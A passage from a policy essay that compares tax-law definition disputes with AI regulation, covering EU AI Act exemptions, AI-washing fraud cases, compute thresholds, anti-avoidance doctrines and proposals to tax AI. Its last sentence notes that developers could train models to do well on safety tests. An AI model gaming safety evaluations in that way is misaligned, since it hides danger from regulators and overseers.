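The EU's AI Act also lets a company decide that its system is outside the strictest rules, but requires it to record that decision. The Act lists uses that are normally high-risk, including recruitment. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a listed system can conclude that it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for departures from earlier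 patterns of decisions, or prepare material for a person who will make the assessment.

A program that converts résumés into a standard format could qualify for the exemption. One that ranks applicants almost certainly could not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating things such as their performance at work. All three employers in the earlier example would therefore be using high-risk software in the EU, whatever weight they gave to its score. The EU's test depends on what the provider built the software to do, which is harder to change than a list of hiring criteria.

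The European Commission's proposed 2026 amendments to the Act would have stopped requiring providers to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. Legislators kept the requirement but simplified the information providers must submit, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must still document their assessment before putting the system on the market, and a regulator can ask to see it. The Act allows fines for providers that misclassify a system to avoid its requirements.

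Registration should make it possible to count the companies that claim the exemption, which nobody can do in New York. But providers do not have to register if they decide that their software is not an AI system or that its use is not on the list. An estimate of avoidance based on the register would therefore leave them out.

There is no useful data yet on how companies have responded. The duties for listed high-risk systems begin on December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Companies now deciding which jobs count as "preparatory" are doing so before officials or courts have settled the question.

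### Companies that claimed AI they did not have

Some companies have had the opposite incentive, because investors and customers will pay more for a product that uses AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely claimed to use clients' data in AI models that helped choose investments. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

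Two later cases concerned hidden human labour. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying that its software for taking drive-through orders removed the need for human order-takers, when most orders had required human help. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

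An employer in New York avoids the hiring law by showing that people make more of the decision, while these companies stood to gain by saying that people did less of the work. Software owners similarly called their software tangible for one tax and intangible for another. The comparison is only partial, because none of the four cases involved a company that told investors its product was AI and told a regulator that it was not.

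The SEC and the prosecutors did not need a legal definition of AI because they relied on general laws against fraud and misleading statements, and compared what a company had said with what it was doing. In Presto's case, the question was whether its drive-through orders needed a person. The cases are therefore good evidence that companies misuse the AI label when it is profitable, but they offer little guidance on how a court would interpret "AI system" in a statute.

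### No known case involving training compute

No developer is widely known to have kept a model's training compute below a statutory threshold to avoid the duties above it. The redesigned chips are the nearest equivalent, but the limit in that case applied to the performance of exported hardware, and chips that exceeded it were shut out of a market altogether.

Such a case could go unnoticed outside the company. A developer might also end a training run early because it has run out of money, needs the chips for another project or has stopped seeing much improvement. Outside estimates are too rough to distinguish a run just below 10²⁶ FLOP from one just above it. Convincing evidence would probably have to come from inside the company, such as records showing that managers scaled back a planned run after a lawyer pointed out the threshold.

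## Where the comparison between tax and AI holds and where it fails

In a tax dispute, records of why managers scaled back a training run would be ordinary evidence. Forvis Mazars' *Economic Substance Doctrine After Codification* (2026), an accounting firm's guide to recent American cases, suggests that companies keep board papers, internal memos and financial models from the time of a deal, because a court may ask why they made it. Tax agencies also receive yearly returns, which they can audit, and the taxpayer often has to prove an assessment wrong. By contrast, an employer that considers itself exempt from New York City's hiring law files nothing.

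This difference strengthens the warning from tax law. States with all these powers still disagreed for decades about tapes and downloads, so an AI regulator with less information will probably do worse with similar wording. The difference also limits which remedies an AI law can copy from tax law. Alabama, for example, can base its sales tax on separate charges only because its auditors can demand the invoices.

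AI also changes faster than courts decide cases. In 2006 a Brazilian subsidiary of the manufacturer 3M paid its American parent $5.1 million in royalties, the most that Brazilian law allowed, and the IRS wanted to tax 3M as if it had received more. 3M won on appeal nineteen years later (Current Federal Tax Developments, *Eighth Circuit Reverses Tax Court in 3M*, 2025). If the largest AI training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's median estimate, it would be almost 100 times bigger at the end of even a three-year case than at the start.

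Court delays did the most harm in tax when a definition depended on a technology that was later replaced, such as punched cards. The Treasury's distinction between a copy and a copyright, which does not depend on a particular technology, has lasted since 1998. The rapid development of AI therefore strengthens the case for defining it by features that are unlikely to change, such as the kind of decision a system influences.

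A government can usually correct a wrong tax by repaying it. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, paid a disputed bill and sued for a $110 million refund, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026). But if an AI model helps somebody build a weapon that kills people, no court can undo the deaths. This weakens any argument from tax law for starting with a rough definition of AI and letting judges improve it over the years. That approach suits a lender's scoring software better, since the lender can reconsider an applicant, though the applicant may have lost the house by then. A definition that covers too much is also harder to correct in AI regulation, because nobody repays a developer for a safety audit that the law turned out not to require, whereas a state that taxes an exempt program returns the money.

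### Few firms and a different aim

The question of how to tax software arises in millions of sales, but only twelve companies were known to have passed the EU's compute threshold by June 2025. By Kaplow's reasoning, detailed rules therefore suit hiring and lending software better than frontier models, because thousands of businesses use such software and officials could examine each frontier developer individually.

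A frontier law covers few firms, so it will also produce few lawsuits, and its vague terms may stay vague. Each mistake in coverage also matters more. A tax agency that misses 1 per cent of its taxpayers loses roughly 1 per cent of its revenue, but a safety regulator that misses one developer in twelve may have missed the only dangerous one.

Tax and AI rules differ most in the purpose of the lines they draw. A tax on standard software works if it brings in money and treats competing sellers alike, and officials need to know very little about the programs. A compute threshold is meant to pick out dangerous models, so it fails if those models fall on the wrong side of it, however fairly it treats developers. Weisbach's advice to put a line where it changes behaviour least is less useful for safety laws, because changing behaviour may be their aim.

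Not every tax provision is meant to raise revenue, however. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, estimates that Congress would need only about 150 of the tax code's 5,000 pages to raise and redistribute money, and that it uses the rest to encourage or discourage activities. One such provision, the research credit, is the closest tax precedent for a frontier AI law because officials had to identify innovation, much as a safety regulator has to identify danger. The precedent is unpromising because the test proved slow and expensive to apply.

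### Rules against avoidance

When firms escape a duty by changing only the form of a deal, an anti-avoidance rule lets officials ignore the change. The American version is the economic substance doctrine. Preng, Webber and Vasquez explain in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* that judges developed it in cases going back to *Gregory v. Helvering*. Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

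A company that fails either test loses the tax benefit. It also generally pays a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or 40 per cent if it did not adequately disclose the facts. It usually cannot avoid the penalty by showing that it acted in good faith.

The economic substance doctrine worked against Liberty Global after a quicker remedy had failed. In 2017, Congress created a new deduction and a new tax with slightly different starting dates, and the company designed a four-step reorganization, Project Soy, to exploit the gap. The Treasury issued temporary regulations to close it, but a district court struck them down because the Treasury had not first asked for public comment. The government then relied on the doctrine. According to Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court* (2026), Liberty Global conceded that it failed both of the doctrine's tests but argued that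 the doctrine was not relevant because each step was a basic business transaction.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company in April 2026 by two votes to one. The majority looked at the four steps together and held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically to get "a benefit not intended by Congress". Judge Eid, who dissented, would apply the doctrine only when a tax rule itself depends on economic reality. Some rules do not, such as the check-the-box regulations, which let a business choose its tax status without giving a business reason.

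The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, in force since July 2013, is narrower. *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), from the British tax authority, HMRC, explains that the rule covers arrangements with a tax advantage as a main purpose, but only if they are abusive, meaning they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The repetition is deliberate, because an arrangement survives if somebody could reasonably think it reasonable, even if the judge does not. A hairdresser may therefore form a company partly to save tax. Signs of abuse include contrived steps and results that conflict with the policy behind the tax. HMRC must prove the abuse and must first ask an independent panel for its opinion.

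An AI statute could use either approach, with its own duties in place of the tax. The table gives the likely results for four invented cases, three involving a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and one involving a hiring law like New York's.

| What the company does | American tests | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP only to avoid the duties | Duties apply | Probably no duties |
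| Trains two halves of a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and joins them, only to avoid the duties | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| Renames its hiring criteria but decides exactly as before | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| Distils a dangerous model to sell a cheaper product | No duties | No duties |

A developer that stops training early does have a weaker model, and legislators may have wanted that result. Under the American tests, the duties would still apply because the developer stopped only to avoid them. The British test handles the case better because it considers the policy behind the threshold. Eid's view of the American doctrine would probably also spare the developer, since a compute threshold does not depend on anyone's motives.

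Neither approach covers the developer that distils a model for ordinary commercial reasons, even though its product may be the most dangerous of the four. Anti-avoidance rules work against companies that deliberately arrange to fall outside a law's scope, but they don't help when the scope itself is wrong. They also apply only after the fact, which is a bigger problem for AI than for tax. HMRC can recalculate a tax bill based on what the taxpayer would most likely have done if it had not been avoiding tax. An AI regulator could order a developer to test its model, but the order would come too late for the testing to happen before release.

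The main objection is that nobody can be sure when such a rule applies. Steptoe complains in *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* that the majority gave no clear framework for deciding relevance. Law firms that advise taxpayers have an interest in saying so, but judges disagree as well. The Tax Court held unanimously in 2025 that relevance must be decided separately. In August 2026 the full appeals court refused to rehear Liberty Global's case, although three judges voted to rehear it. Judge Eid wrote in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026) that the majority's approach "gives too much deference to courts and the government".

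Such discretion is more worrying in AI, because an official with a vague power over a dozen companies could use it to favour some of them. The British safeguards reduce that danger, but people have disagreed about whether they make the rule narrow enough. Hatjantonas (2012), in *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test*, doubted that the draft wording would achieve its aim and feared that the rule would be more intrusive than its designer had proposed. HMRC acknowledges in its guidance that the rule cannot reach many of the international arrangements that caused a public outcry just before Parliament passed the rule, which suggests that the limits are real.

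The American penalties may be easier to adapt than the tests. A company with $1 million of unpaid tax pays a penalty of $200,000 if it disclosed the facts and $400,000 if it did not. An AI law could likewise halve the fine for a developer that had described a borderline case to the regulator, and these disclosures would give officials some of the information they now lack.

### Advance rulings, related companies and safe harbours

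A company would face less uncertainty if it could ask the authority in advance how a rule applies. HMRC gives advance clearances under many specific tax provisions, though the general anti-abuse rule has no clearance system of its own. A clearance protects a company only if the company supplied all the relevant information, and HMRC can still challenge parts of a wider plan that the application left out.

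Under an AI law, a developer could submit its planned compute, its training method and any earlier models it would build on, and learn before training whether the law would apply. A regulator could easily manage this for a dozen developers, though each ruling should lapse if the plan changes. But developers would have to reveal valuable plans, and competitors could not check that they had received the same treatment. Tax agencies can publish rulings without naming the taxpayer, but there are so few AI developers that readers could often guess which one had asked.

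Aggregation rules deal with companies that divide themselves to stay below a threshold. California's frontier law treats three subsidiaries with $200 million in revenue each as one company with $600 million, above its $500 million threshold. A law can also combine steps, so that three rounds of training on the same model at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each count as 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Forvis Mazars observes that taxpayers often want a court to examine one step with a plausible business reason, while the IRS wants it to examine the whole sequence. The choice can decide the case, so a statute should state whether to examine each step separately or the whole sequence.

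The objection to aggregation is that it can combine people who are not acting together. Several unconnected developers might improve an openly released model in turn and together exceed the threshold without planning to. A test of common ownership also creates another notch. If the law combines companies with 50 per cent of their shares in common, some owners will keep to 49 per cent to avoid the rule.

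Safe harbours, like the one Leahey proposed for software with minor remote features, give the most certainty. Liberty Global's defeat shows why legislators should put them in the statute. The company relied on legislative history suggesting that the doctrine would not affect basic business transactions, but the judges said the text of the law contained no such exception.

Companies will design products to fit a safe harbour, and a dangerous product that fits stays exempt until officials change the conditions. This weakness poses little risk for a program that reformats résumés, but it would pose a serious risk for a frontier model exempted because of its scores on a published list of tests.

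### Who decides what the words mean

American courts now give federal agencies less authority over the meaning of statutes. From 1984, under the Chevron doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider an agency's view, especially one the agency adopted early and has kept.

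In 2023 the Tax Court narrowly ruled for the IRS in the 3M case, partly because it considered the Treasury's regulation a reasonable interpretation. After the Loper Bright decision, the appeals court gave the IRS's interpretation no special weight and reversed, as Crowell & Moring's *Blocking the Blocked Income Rules* describes. Bloomberg Government's *When Courts Say No* (2025) predicted that courts would reject more regulations. A federal agency that tried to settle the meaning of "AI system" through guidance would also risk having a court reject its interpretation.

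Critics predicted this. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, quoted in The New Republic, listed the rules that will constrain AI among the matters at stake. Brookings' *As technology races forward* objected that judges without expertise would substitute their own judgment for that of expert agencies. The introduction to the Aspen Digital handbook concludes that legislators can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

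That overstates the decision, because the Supreme Court accepted that a statute may expressly give an agency the power to define a term. It cited a labour law that exempts certain companions "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". Congress could likewise let an agency define "frontier model", and proposals to let officials change compute thresholds already do something similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* suggests that courts may also become more willing to find that Congress has delegated authority. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* defends the decision and predicts that its effects will take years and may be small, because the Supreme Court had not relied on Chevron since 2016.

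For AI legislation, the decision mainly makes it riskier for Congress to enact a vague term and hope that an agency will clarify it. Congress can instead put a number in the statute, which soon becomes outdated, or expressly delegate the definition. Delegation does not guarantee a good definition; the Treasury tried to define debt and failed. The decision concerns how federal courts review federal agencies, so it does not control how California's courts interpret California's law. It also has no bearing on the European Commission's guidelines, which never bound judges.

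### Proposals to tax AI

A legislature that taxed AI would have to define it for both tax and regulation. In 2017, a draft report for the European Parliament suggested examining a tax on robots' work to pay for retraining workers, but the final version dropped the idea. *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes an income tax on "autonomous" AI programs, with a rate that would rise with measured harms, such as how often a program generates made-up facts or how much copyrighted text it uses.

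A rate that rises gradually could avoid much of the notch that a threshold creates, and officials could revise the measures as AI changed. Avi-Yonah contrasts this with the EU's approach, which he thinks assumes that legislators can classify AI once and the classification will stay correct.

The proposal still needs a definition of autonomous AI. Avi-Yonah and colleagues start with Lucas de Lima Carvalho's, which requires that no human control the system directly or indirectly. Under Carvalho's definition, a person controls the system if they profit from it, own its assets and can stop it. That definition would exclude ChatGPT and every other current program, so Avi-Yonah and colleagues instead call a system autonomous if neither its programmers nor its owner can "dictate, replicate, or predict" what it will do, because it learns from its own experience.

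This wording is meant to include ChatGPT, but a developer could dispute that it does. Programmers can often get a language model to repeat an answer by turning off the randomness in its settings, which might count as replicating what it does. A spam filter that learns from each day's messages might be autonomous, though hardly anyone would want to tax it separately. Avi-Yonah and colleagues also confine the tax to "narrow" AI, because they regard general intelligence as still theoretical. A company could therefore argue that its most capable system is no longer narrow and so is exempt from the tax.

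The proposal would also make aggregation rules harder to apply. To separate a program's income from its owner's, Avi-Yonah and colleagues would make the owner fully liable for the program's harms unless the owner put it in a company with no other assets. They expect every owner to do so. Regulators applying a revenue threshold would then have to trace all those companies back to their owner, and anyone the program harmed might find little money to claim.

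### Leaving AI out of the law

If every definition leads to new disputes, legislators may do better without one. Nicholas Garcia argues in the Aspen Digital handbook's closing essay that they often don't need one, because discrimination, unsafe products, deception and invasions of privacy are older than AI. A law against one of these harms applies whatever tool caused it. Laws about a particular technology can also favour the designs their drafters knew. Legislators wrote early American telecommunications law around voice calls on dedicated circuits, and data networks were later difficult to classify under it.

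Garcia sees the difficulty of defining AI as a sign that it is not a stable category. He also suggests that companion terms such as "consequential decision" may sometimes be enough on their own. Paul Waller, a researcher at the University of Bradford, would start with fields of use, such as medical diagnosis or policing, and the harms that can occur in them. He calls the EU's technical definition of AI "an unnecessary distraction".

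The tax record supports this view. A sales tax that covered every good and service at one rate would never have needed a definition of software, because the disputes arose from taxing some things differently from others. The fraud cases over exaggerated AI claims needed no definition of AI either. For decisions about people, such as lending and hiring, Garcia and Waller seem to be right, because a rejected borrower has the same complaint whether a computer derived the scoring formula from data or a manager wrote it.

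But a law about conduct has boundaries too. New York's hiring law depends partly on how heavily an employer relies on a tool, and officials have found that hard to check. Regulating conduct also works poorly when the government has to act before any harm occurs. Waller compares AI with the physics behind nuclear energy, and thinks that laboratory experiments generally need no regulation until they leave the laboratory. Governments don't regulate the equations, but they control uranium and plutonium before anyone misuses them. A duty to secure a model during training similarly needs a trigger that exists before anyone uses the model. Garcia accepts that some laws have to define AI, and frontier safety laws are probably among them.

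### Accepting an imperfect line

The other option is to stop looking for a better distinction once there is one that people can easily apply. Most states have kept the distinction between canned and custom software despite its faults, and the Treasury settled on one classification for all cloud transactions. Such rules are tolerable in tax because misclassifying a program costs at most the tax on it, plus interest and legal fees.

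In AI, the argument depends on how much harm a mistake could allow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator can apply a compute threshold to 30 models for $100,000 each, or $3 million in total. Testing what each model can do costs $5 million, or $150 million in total. The better method therefore costs $147 million more, and it is worth the money if it reduces the chance of a disaster by enough:

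reduction in risk needed = extra cost of testing ÷ cost of the disaster

For a disaster that costs $1 billion, the minimum in California's definition of catastrophic damage, testing has to reduce the risk by 14.7 percentage points to justify the extra $147 million. Few tests could do that, so the cheap line is the better choice. For a disaster that costs $100 billion, a reduction of about 0.15 points is enough, and the cheap line is much harder to defend. The calculation also assumes that the tests reveal danger. If developers train their models to do well on the tests, the extra spending will reduce the risk by much less.
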